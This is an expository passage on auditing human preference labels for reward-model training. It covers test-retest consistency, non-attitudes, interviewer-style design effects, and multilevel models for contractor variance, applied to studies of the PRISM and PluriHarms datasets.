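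Collecting more labels makes a shared mistake worse. If five contractors are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time, but if each is right 20% of the time, the majority is right about 6% of the time. Averaging grades, like taking a larger sample, improves reliability but does not remove an error that all the graders share. In the study by Schmidt and colleagues, reliability rose from 0.571 for a single person's grade to 0.802 for the average of three people's grades.

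To find a shared bias, the client needs gold questions designed to expose it. For the fictional order, it could write 100 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other contains a planted mistake, with the correct answer shorter in 50 pairs and longer in the other 50. Giving each of the 200 contractors five pairs of each kind would yield 1,000 answers per kind. If contractors are right 90% of the time when the longer answer is correct but only 60% of the time when the shorter one is, length is affecting choices across the workforce, and removing the lowest scorers won't fix it. The client should first check its instructions and examples, since every contractor read them.

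## Testing whether labels reflect stable judgments

A contractor can pass every gold question, read both answers carefully, and still have no settled view about which one is better. Gold questions can't detect this because they have right answers, while most comparisons don't. The client can learn more by asking the same question again, or rewording it slightly, and checking whether the contractor's choice stays the same.

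### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers took up this problem after *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) compared the political opinions that the same American voters gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's answers in one interview poorly predicted their answers in the next. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas they should have matched less well if people had been gradually changing their minds. On the question of whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the results fitted a simple model in which some people had a firm opinion and everyone else answered as if flipping a coin.

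Survey researchers call this kind of random answer a non-attitude. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Critics of Converse replied that vague questions could produce the same pattern, since someone with a definite opinion might interpret the same question differently each time. When they corrected for this error statistically, the underlying opinions looked much more stable.

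Another explanation, from psychologists, is that people often form a preference when someone asks for it. Ghafouri and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher number, or reacted differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate". People had reasons for their answers, but the question influenced which reasons came to mind.

Asking twice doesn't show whether contractors have firm preferences on some pairs and guess on the rest, or lean toward one answer on every pair. Suppose they have to pick one answer, and they make the same choice 68% of the time when a pair is repeated. This could happen if 36% of choices are firm and the rest are coin flips, half of which match by chance (0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68). It could also happen if contractors have an 80% chance of choosing one answer and a 20% chance of choosing the other on every pair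 (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Asking a third time wouldn't help, because both explanations predict that all three choices will match 52% of the time.

The difference matters for training because an 80–20 lean gives the preferred answer a reward about 1.4 points higher in a reward model, while a random choice contains no information about the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a weak preference, such as choosing one answer in 75% of contexts, can be worth training on. They want to separate it from choices with no preference behind them and from choices that follow the wording or layout.

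### Four kinds of answer

To do this, they divide answers into four types and match each to a test:

| Type | Where the answer comes from | Test that points to it | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The contractor has no preference but has to answer | Same item later: the answer changes | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The contractor builds a view from whatever stands out | Same meaning in other words: the answer changes | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
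| Measurement artifact | The layout, a misunderstanding or careless reading | Order reversed: the answer follows the position | Fix the task or screen contractors |
| Genuine preference | The contractor's own values or tastes | Passes the other tests and fits answers to related items | Use it for training |

The first three tests use the same calculation. Let r(x, c) be a contractor's response to item x under conditions c, which include the time, the wording and the order of the answers. The client changes one condition and calculates

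consistency = share of repeated items with |r(x, c₁) − r(x, c₂)| ≤ τ

For a choice between two answers, τ is 0, so only an identical choice counts as consistent. On a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues set τ at 15. The related-items test uses correlations instead. For example, a contractor who marks down flattery in one conversation should tend to do so in others.

A reworded question has to keep the same meaning. "Is this response helpful?" can be reworded as "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a new criterion.

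The types are harder to separate than they look in the table. Someone with no preference will fail the simple repeat as well as the rewording and order tests. The client therefore has to start with the simple repeat, then check whether changing the wording or order makes the labels even less consistent.

### Identical answers with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which contains conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to participants.

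Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored responses to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, people may have given different scores because one response was better.

An appendix gives a much higher rate of 54.9% for 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. A pool that large probably includes many pairs of different responses that PRISM showed people for the same prompt, and people were supposed to tell those responses apart. The estimate that a typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs seems to have the same problem.

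The strictest comparison required the same prompt, response and chatbot, which left 44 cases. The scores differed by 35 points on average, and by as much as 90. The researchers classified the cases as follows:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
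| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% figure for non-attitudes can't be generalized to all preference labels, because the researchers selected only cases whose scores differed by at least 15 points. They don't say how many exact repeats received similar scores, and they acknowledge that the cases can't show how common each type is.

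The cases may not show opinions changing over time either. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same chatbot side by side, and two replies to a greeting could be identical. Kirk and colleagues explain that most duplicates arose this way, within a single prompt. Someone given two sliders might assume the scores should differ. The person who scored the "Hello" reply three times must have seen it in more than one turn, but many of the other cases may reflect the screen layout.

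Sorting the cases into types also relied on judgment. All 44 cases had failed the same test, so the researchers sorted them using features such as the kind of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. This result largely follows from the method, although they say that content type did not automatically decide the classification.

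### Similar requests in different words

The second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has 100 people's ratings of how harmful each of 150 prompts is, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs using an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. One researcher judged three of these pairs to be equivalent requests in different words.

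Three pairs of equivalent requests received 281 pairs of ratings. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request that used different technical terms.

But the prompts in a pair may not have been equally harmful. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of any original, so two similar prompts in the final set may have been written to differ in harm. The reactor prompts received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, but the first prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and people could reasonably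 find that more dangerous. Without the reactor prompts, the share of gaps above 30 points falls from 16.7% to about 13%.

The other four pairs of prompts allow a check that doesn't require the two prompts to be equivalent. In each pair, the researchers decided in advance which prompt was more harmful. In 31 of 392 pairs of ratings (7.9%), people rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. A subtle difference in meaning can't easily explain that gap, but moving the slider by mistake could.

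Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey of only 15 people, in which two (about 13%) changed a rating by at least 15 points after a rewording. The average shift on the two reworded pairs was 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with only two people changing a rating by 15 or more.

### Who counts as inconsistent

The paper's most serious claim is that inconsistency biases harm ratings downward. People above the median on a measure of inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than people below it, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If this is right, collecting more labels won't remove the bias.

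The measure doesn't use repeated ratings, however. It takes all the prompts a person rated on one theme, such as privacy, and calculates

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within the theme / expected variance for a random set of the same size

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes. But a careful rater can also have a high ratio, because PluriHarms contains mild and severe prompts on similar themes. Suppose one contractor rates five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how harmful each one is, and another rates all five about 80 because any question about privacy seems dangerous. The first contractor will tend to have the higher ratio and the lower average harm rating, but may have been more careful.

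The effect of filtering is also smaller than it first appears. The paper reports that removing inconsistent people flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of five people and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of participants flipped 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% figure may combine the two, since they total 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

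Some flips would happen whichever people the researchers removed, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. Comparing the result with that from a random half of the participants would show how many flips to expect anyway, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues also didn't retrain a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

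### Scores and choices

Both datasets use 100-point scales, on which it is hard to give exactly the same rating twice. Suppose a contractor's opinion of an answer never changes, but they place the slider slightly differently each time, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 14 points (10 × √2). The two ratings will differ by 15 points or more about 29% of the time, and by more than 30 about 3% of the time. Ordinary imprecision could therefore explain many of the 15-point gaps, but it would have to be considerably larger to explain all the 30-point ones.

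A choice between two answers is less sensitive to this imprecision. If the contractor values two answers 30 points apart, the choices will match about 97% of the time. That falls to about 54%, close to chance, when the answers are only 5 points apart. Kirk and colleagues recommend treating PRISM scores within 5 to 10 points of each other as ties, partly because of how people scored duplicates.

Other studies also suggest that people reproduce comparisons better than exact scores. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people twice judged how much the sections of 50 papers contributed, and their rankings of the sections were more reproducible than their scores. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot responses were, then saw some pairs again after a delay, in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of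 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. With so few cases, the differences between these counts could easily be due to chance.

Pairwise preferences can still be unstable. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices overall, but only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) in which they had first called one answer "slightly better". The rate was about 15 percentage points higher for "much better" choices. A gap like this would be expected if many of the changes were close calls, but in a sample this small it is only about 1.4 standard errors.

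Labels also depend on how the client asks for them. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four chatbots at a time, then rate and rank them. Ratings and rankings gave the same favourite in 68.8% of trials, even though participants did both in the same session. The order of the chatbots had only a small effect. Participants gave the top rank to the chatbot in the last position 28.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

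The same participants saw a statement they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This test is easy to pass, because people may be inclined to agree with their own words. Even people with steady general views about chatbots could waver between two particular answers.

### Other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that inconsistent contractors weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. This is only partly convincing, because passing an easy check is weak evidence of effort on the next item, and a greeting is the kind of item where someone might stop paying attention. A contractor who doesn't care about an item and one who isn't reading it can produce the same scores. Timing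 records would help distinguish them.

A statistician might instead keep all the labels and model the noise better by estimating the reliability of each contractor and item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that the four types need different treatment. Rewriting an instruction can fix a wording effect, but it can't create a preference where there is none. This is a good argument even if their evidence for a bias towards lower harm ratings is weak.

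Random errors average out over many labels, although they make the reward model underestimate how strongly people prefer one answer. Others may therefore argue that current methods already work well enough. But averaging does not remove the effect of a phrase or a position that pushes many contractors the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody knows how common such biases are in commercial data, or how much they affect finished chatbots.

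They also answer two practical objections. One is that human feedback may become less important as developers use more automated rewards. They reply that it remains central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. The other is the cost of repeating labels. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job at 50 cents a label adds $250 to a $5,000 budget, which is cheap compared with training on meaningless labels.

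### Consistent contractors who mean different things

A contractor can pass every repeat test and still judge answers by a criterion the client didn't intend. Suppose a user writes that they are panicking before an exam. One contractor takes "helpful" to mean informative and chooses the answer with a revision plan. Another takes it to mean emotionally supportive and chooses the reassuring answer. Each makes the same choice again a month later. A reward model trained on their labels learns a mixture of the two criteria that depends on how many contractors of each kind the vendor hired.

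There is some evidence that people disagree about labels in consistent ways. When Chew and colleagues had four people judge each other's labels, much of the disagreement came from steady differences in how strict each person was and whose labels they tended to accept. *From Citations to Contributions* found that a language model repeated its judgments more reliably than people did, but warned that it, too, could be repeating the same bias each time.

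Survey researchers look for differing interpretations with tests of differential item functioning. These compare people from different groups who answer most items alike, and look for individual items on which they still differ. For the invented order, the client could have all 200 contractors judge the same 20 pairs, each with one more informative answer and one more supportive answer. For each pair, it would then fit

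log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G

P is the probability that a contractor chooses the informative answer in this pair, S is how often the contractor chose the informative answer in the other 19 pairs, and G is 0 for Vendor X and 1 for Vendor Y. If b₂ is clearly different from 0, contractors with similar values of S treat this pair differently depending on their vendor.

Suppose 40 contractors from each vendor have similar values of S. On the exam question, 28 of Vendor X's contractors (70%) and 16 of Vendor Y's (40%) choose the informative answer. The gap is about 2.8 standard errors. One gap of this size among 20 pairs could still be due to chance, so the client should check similar questions about distress. If the gap appears there too, Vendor Y may have told its contractors to put reassurance first when a user is upset.

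The test cannot detect a difference in interpretation that affects every pair. If Vendor Y's contractors interpreted "helpful" as "supportive" on every pair, they would have lower values of S, and the formula would match them with the few people at Vendor X who did the same, so no single pair would stand out. The client therefore also has to compare the vendors' average values of S.

Even a clear result doesn't show whether the groups understand the word differently or want different things from a chatbot. Cognitive interviews can help distinguish the two. If the groups understand the word differently, the client should rewrite the instruction. If they want different things, a clearer instruction won't make them agree, and the client has to decide whether its chatbot should serve both groups.

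### A repeat test for the invented order

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each contractor's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In the invented order, 15 repeats per contractor, or 3,000 in total, would meet both guidelines and add 7.5% to the work. Fifteen repeats are too few to judge an individual contractor, but the 3,000 together are enough to assess the delivery and compare the vendors.

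The client should draw the 15 pairs at random from each contractor's first 100 comparisons, taking about half from close calls and half from pairs with a clear difference. Its own staff or an existing reward model can sort the pairs beforehand. The client then repeats five pairs unchanged, five with the two answers swapped, and five with a reworded instruction. Some new pairs should also carry the reworded instruction, so that contractors can't use it to spot the repeats.

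Each repeat should come at least a week after the original, in a different work session. Ghafouri and colleagues allow a gap of as few as 20 items within a session, but a contractor could easily remember a striking answer for that long. The vendor therefore has to spread each person's work over at least two weeks. Much longer gaps would make it harder to tell an unstable choice from a real change of mind.

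Each kind of repeat produces 1,000 results. If about 80% of choices match, the difference between two kinds has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the client can ignore gaps of a point or two. Some possible results are:

| Unchanged | Answers swapped | Instruction reworded | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 87% | 86% | Most choices are stable |
| 88% | 74% | 87% | Some contractors favour a position on the screen |
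| 88% | 87% | 74% | The wording affects many choices |
| 62% | 61% | 62% | Many choices are close calls, non-attitudes or careless |

The result in the last row can have more than one cause. If contractors repeat 90% of their choices on clear pairs but few on close ones, they are probably reading carefully and the answers in the close pairs are hard to tell apart. Some labels on close pairs may still reflect a slight preference. If contractors also change their choices on clear pairs, the client should check timing records and gold scores before blaming the question.

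The client should then compare the vendors. With 500 unchanged repeats each, the difference between their repeat rates has a standard error of about 3 points. If Vendor X's contractors repeat 85% of their choices and Vendor Y's repeat 75%, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Because both vendors received the same mix of prompts, the difference probably comes from the people or how they worked. However the client handles unstable labels, it should keep both choices in the file and mark the second as a repeat. Otherwise, one person's view of a pair will count as two people's when the reward model is trained.

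## Measuring how much labels depend on who made them

Even when contractors' choices are stable, the labels depend partly on whom the vendor hired. An auditor has to measure this dependence before trusting any average calculated from the labels.

### Interviewer effects in surveys

Interviewers who ask similar people the same questions get somewhat different answers. Some misread questions or hint at an answer, and respondents may react to an interviewer's age, sex or voice. *Explaining Interviewer Effects* (West and Blom, 2017) reviews research on how interviewers influence which households get onto the sampling list, who agrees to take part, what they answer and how the answers are processed.

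Survey researchers measure the effect on answers with the intraclass correlation, ρ:

ρ = variance between interviewers / total variance

The intra-interviewer correlation is 0 if answers collected by the same interviewer are no more alike than those collected by different interviewers, and 1 if each interviewer gets the same answer from everyone they interview. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) gives a range from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02. Averages tend to be closer to 0.01 in telephone surveys and 0.02 in face-to-face ones.

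Interviewer effects seem most likely on questions about attitudes to characteristics such as race, according to *Interviewer effects in public health surveys* (2010). People tend to give socially acceptable answers to such questions, and what seems acceptable can depend on who is asking. Opinion questions in general are not consistently more prone to these effects than factual ones.

Preference labels could easily have a larger ρ than this. A contractor is both respondent and interviewer, so ρ includes their own tastes as well as any quirks in how they do the job.

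### From intraclass correlation to design effect

Even a small ρ matters when each person makes many labels. For example, a label can be scored 1 if the contractor chose the longer answer and 0 if not. Its variance, V, is about 0.25 when contractors choose the longer answer about half the time.

Now add up one contractor's m labels. If they were independent, the total would have a variance of mV. But each label also varies together with the contractor's other m − 1 labels, and each of these m(m − 1) pairings adds ρV. The variance of the total is therefore

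mV + m(m − 1)ρV = mV × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Different contractors' totals are independent, so the same factor applies to the average of the whole delivery. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of labels by it gives the effective number of labels, which is how many independent labels would produce an equally precise average.

In the invented order, 200 contractors make 200 labels each:

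| ρ | Spread of contractors' own rates (standard deviation) | Design effect | Effective labels out of 40,000 | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 1 | 40,000 | 0.25 points |
| 0.01 | 5 points | 3.0 | 13,400 | 0.43 points |
| 0.02 | 7 points | 5.0 | 8,000 | 0.56 points |
| 0.05 | 11 points | 10.9 | 3,700 | 0.83 points |
| 0.10 | 16 points | 20.9 | 1,900 | 1.14 points |

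Even a ρ as small as 0.02 would roughly double the variance in a survey with 50 interviews per interviewer, and it multiplies the variance by five with 200 labels per contractor. The split-ballot test on the sentence about length had a design effect of 2.9 with 50 labels per contractor, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.04.

Buying more labels from the same people barely increases the effective number of labels. At ρ = 0.10, doubling everyone's workload to 400 labels raises it only from about 1,910 to 1,960, and it cannot exceed 200/0.10 = 2,000 however many labels each person makes. Spending the same money on another 200 contractors would double the effective number. Uneven workloads reduce it. If 20 people made 32,000 of the labels, much as a small group did in Anthropic's 2022 project, their labels would be equivalent to about 970 independent ones even at ρ = 0.02.

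The value of ρ also affects how unusual an individual contractor looks. Take the contractor who chose the chattier answer 150 times out of 200 when most colleagues did so about 100 times. If ρ for chattiness is 0.02, fewer than one in six deliveries from 200 contractors would include someone this far above the average. If ρ is 0.10, the client should expect about 12 such contractors in each delivery, and singling one out for retraining would make little sense.

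### Averages and reward models

The effective number describes the precision of an average, such as how often the longer answer won. A reward model trained on these 40,000 labels may still be better than one trained on 8,000 independent ones, because a reward model learns many things at once, each with its own ρ. Contractors may differ a lot in how much they like length but hardly at all in whether they reject an answer with an obvious arithmetic mistake. In that case, nearly all 40,000 labels help the model learn about arithmetic, but what it learns about length depends heavily on which 200 people the vendor hired.

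Some evidence suggests that ignoring who made the labels reduces overall accuracy only slightly. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 chatbot responses that 1,396 people had rated for the PRISM dataset. A model given no information about the individual rater ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly. Adding information about the rater, such as their stated priorities or their other ratings, improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points. Using a better model, still without information about the rater, improved it by 1.11 points.

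The participants had a median of only six conversations each, so the researchers had little data on each person. A vendor's contractor who has made 200 labels provides much more. Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure if the client is worried about length, because a reward model could predict most choices well and still have learned an unrepresentative group's preference for long answers.

### Why "chose A" is the wrong outcome

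A survey answer such as "yes" means the same thing whoever gives it, but "chose A" in a comparison means only that the contractor picked whichever answer the software labeled A. Suppose one contractor always picks the longer answer and another always picks the shorter one. If the software places the answers at random, both will choose A about 100 times in 200. An auditor who measured ρ on "chose A" would then find no difference between the two contractors, even though they disagree on every pair.

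The auditor has to recode each choice by a feature of the chosen answer, such as whether it was longer, warmer or more hedged than the other, or whether it refused the request. The original label, "chose A", is useful only for finding contractors who favour one side of the screen.

Software can count words and headings, but measuring warmth and hedging requires a classifier or human coders, who shouldn't see which answer won. For each feature, the auditor should use only pairs in which the answers clearly differ, and there may be very few. If exactly one answer refuses in 2% of the pairs ordered, each contractor sees only about four such pairs, so the client may have to add more of them to each contractor's work.

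Features also tend to come together. A contractor who seems to like hedging may just like length, because longer answers contain more caveats. A regression can separate the two by giving each contractor a personal weight on each feature:

log(P(A) / (1 − P(A))) = (b₁ + v₁)d₁ + (b₂ + v₂)d₂

Here d₁ is how much longer A is than B, and d₂ is how much more hedged A is. The average contractor has weights b₁ and b₂, and v₁ and v₂ are how much one person's weights differ from those. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with a score built from two features, so the weights are in the reward model's units.

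Chen and colleagues estimated personal weights of this kind from PRISM's ratings. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their scores, they found an average weight on length of 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter responses. People also differed in how much they marked down refusals and rewarded lists. A second method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the differences over length. Individuals' weights were even harder to estimate reliably. Estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02.

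### Random assignment

An auditor can compare contractors' choices only if the contractors judged similar sets of comparisons. Suppose 100 contractors get only medical questions, where the longer answer wins 70% of the time, and the other 100 get only creative writing, where it wins 50% of the time. Even if everyone judges in exactly the same way within each subject, ρ will be about 0.04 and the design effect will be above 9. The auditor will then wrongly attribute the difference between subjects to the contractors.

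In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that people gave answer length more weight after longer prompts and in conversations on controversial topics. A vendor that routes controversial prompts to its most experienced staff would therefore make those staff look unusually fond of long answers.

The same problem affects surveys, because interviewers usually work near home. Rashidi (2026), in *Effects of interviewers on response to income and wealth items*, studied 41,934 older people in 12 European countries. About 38% of those asked how much money they had in their bank accounts gave no answer. Interviewers who expected people to reveal their income generally got more answers to financial questions. Their confidence may have helped, but they were not randomly assigned to respondents, so they may also have worked in places where people talk more freely about money.

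Statisticians can partly correct for the lack of random assignment. *The anchoring method* uses characteristics that an interviewer is unlikely to influence, such as a respondent's age, to remove differences that come from where the interviewer worked. An auditor could similarly use the prompt's topic and the difference in length between the two answers, since both are fixed before a contractor sees the pair. But the method adjusts only for recorded characteristics, and the paper doesn't present it as a replacement for random assignment, which also deals with differences nobody thought of.

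The client should therefore have software draw each contractor's comparisons at random from the whole order, across both vendors. If some prompts need a specialist, the software can draw separately within each specialism. When contractors skip tasks, they undo some of the randomness, so the log should include skipped comparisons too.

### Fitting the model

The auditor can then fit a multilevel model, which estimates how much choices vary between contractors and between comparisons at the same time. For "chose the longer answer", it is

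log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁G + uⱼ + vᵢ

G is 0 for Vendor X and 1 for Vendor Y. The term uⱼ is high for comparisons in which most people prefer the longer answer, and vᵢ is high for contractors who tend to choose longer answers whatever the comparison. Statisticians call uⱼ and vᵢ crossed effects when each contractor judges many comparisons and several contractors judge each comparison.

The model gives a variance for u and another for v. The remaining variation in a single yes-or-no choice has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, on this scale. The contractor share is therefore

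σ²ᵥ / (σ²ᵤ + σ²ᵥ + 3.29)

The design effect is calculated from ρ on the scale of the choices themselves, where it is usually somewhat lower. Fitting the same model directly to the 0s and 1s approximates this value well.

The invented order has one label per comparison. If comparisons are assigned to contractors at random, that is enough to estimate the contractor share, but not to separate difficult comparisons from random variation. Having five contractors judge each of 1,000 comparisons would make that separation possible and add 4,000 labels, or 10%, to the order.

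A simpler calculation is a useful check on the software's output. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 sets of ratings of film recommendation dialogues, covering 18 qualities. In a model with no term for the rater, the reliability of a single rating was zero for 17 of the 18. In a crossed model, which includes that term, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.30. They concluded that differences in strictness between raters had hidden the differences between dialogues. But both reliability formulas count strictness as noise, so the two results should have been close, as they were for the remaining quality. The 17 zeros look more like a failure to fit the first model than an effect of strictness.

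Estimates for individuals also need care, especially when they rest on few labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) calculated a reliability score for each person behind two sets of preference labels. Most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, and the extremely low ones came mainly from people who had labelled very little. A multilevel model makes such extremes less likely by pulling each person's estimate toward the average, more strongly when there are fewer labels. Suppose the average contractor chooses the longer answer 50% of the time and ρ is 0.02. Someone who chose it in 8 of 10 comparisons gets an estimate of about 55%, while someone who chose it in 150 of 200 gets about 70%.

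### Why two vendors are too few

The model treats contractors as a sample from a larger pool but estimates a plain difference between the vendors, because two vendors provide only one gap from which to judge how much vendors vary in general. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time at Vendor X and 56% at Vendor Y. The estimated standard deviation among vendors is 4/√2, or 2.8 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 90 points, even if both percentages are exact. With ten vendors and the same estimate, the interval would run from about 1.9 to 5.2 points.

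The client can still compare vendors X and Y. If ρ among contractors is 0.02, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 1.1 points and is hard to attribute to chance. If ρ is 0.10, the standard error is 2.3 points and the gap might be due to chance. Neither result helps the client predict how a third vendor would do.

Not knowing how much vendors differ is a serious problem, because contractors at the same vendor share trainers, supervisors and chat channels. Suppose vendors' true rates vary with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. Labels from different contractors at the same vendor then have a correlation of 0.001, but each label shares that correlation with 19,800 others, which together add nearly 20 to the design effect. An average meant to hold for vendors in general would therefore have a design effect of about 25 rather than 5, and data from two vendors would not reveal the increase.

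### Measurements from labels

Almost nobody has published a ρ for the contractors who make commercial preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (30 September 2026) that it "has not been directly measured". The available figures come from related tasks.

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three Bangla speakers rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion in 290 sentences. Each person rated every model's emojis for every sentence, giving 6,960 ratings. Leaving aside the average differences between the models, 29.1% of the variance came from who gave the rating and only 7.3% from the sentence. The usual analysis, which treats the three people as the only raters of interest, found clear differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but an analysis that treated them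 as a sample of possible raters found no clear differences in any pair.

They then estimated how many people a reliable ranking of the models would need. Leaving out some small terms, the formula is

G = S / (S + D/n)

S is the variance of the models' true average ratings, D is the variance from people disagreeing about which models are better, and n is the number of people. The published figures imply an S of about 0.012 and a D of about 0.07, so three people give a reliability of about 0.34. Reaching 0.8 takes 27 people by the full formula. Adding sentences doesn't reduce D, so it can't substitute for adding people.

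The figure of 27 is probably too low. Sadab and Sakhawat took S from the observed spread of the eight models' averages, as if all of it reflected real differences between the models. With three raters, disagreement alone should produce a variance of about 0.07/3 = 0.023, which is more than they observed. The true S could be close to zero, and then no realistic number of raters would be enough.

The 29.1% doesn't apply to comparisons either. One person's ratings averaged 2.86 and another's 4.35, so much of the variance comes from differences in strictness. A strict contractor marks down both answers in a pair, which leaves the choice between them unchanged. However, the raters' different attitudes to length would affect their choices. The raters also responded differently to emojis, as each additional one raised one person's rating by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, and had no clear effect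 on the third's.

A later study collected data closer to preference labels. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026), seven students read 60 pairs of AI-written short stories and chose the better one in each. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason before answering. The researchers recorded whether each reader chose that story and fitted a statistical model with crossed effects for readers and pairs.

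| Comparison | Chose the reasoning model's story | Variance between pairs | Variance between readers | Reader share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 0.30 | 0.22 | 6% |
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 0 | 0.49 | 13% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 0 | 0.58 | 15% |

The last column is calculated from the published variances. On the scale of the choices themselves, these shares correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.05 to 0.12, well above the usual figure for interviewers. If contractors in the hypothetical order differed this much, their 40,000 labels would carry only as much information as 1,600 to 3,700 independent labels.

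The study also shows that ignoring differences between readers can make a result look too certain. When the researchers resampled only the story pairs, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of the resamples. Once they allowed for differences between readers, the 95% interval for the first GPT-5 comparison ran from 43% to 78%, which includes an even split. Individual readers chose the reasoning model's story between 37% and 80% of the time.

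Seven students are far too few to estimate precisely how much readers vary, and people's tastes may differ more in fiction than in everyday answers. Still, the students made real choices between pairs of AI texts, and the results suggest that a client shouldn't assume 0.02 without measuring its own contractors.

### The strain hypothesis

Contractors can also resemble each other because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. The stress might come from distressing prompts in the comparisons or from other work, such as moderating violent content for the same vendor.

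In a simple model, if a fraction f of labels come from people in a state that raises their chance of choosing the validating answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the increase is 3 percentage points, which a reward model would learn as if it were an ordinary preference.

Correlation between contractors makes this shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size. In one example, 1,000 people each make one label, working in groups of 200 under shared conditions. With an assumed correlation (ρ) of 0.1 within each group, their labels count as only about 48 independent ones.

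This is an untested hypothesis, and every number in it is illustrative. The evidence that data work causes psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels in the proposed direction. Tired or distressed people might just as plausibly choose the shorter answer to finish sooner. The paper describes the hypothesis as weaker if choices stay stable over time after an auditor accounts for the topic, the model version and changes to the instructions.

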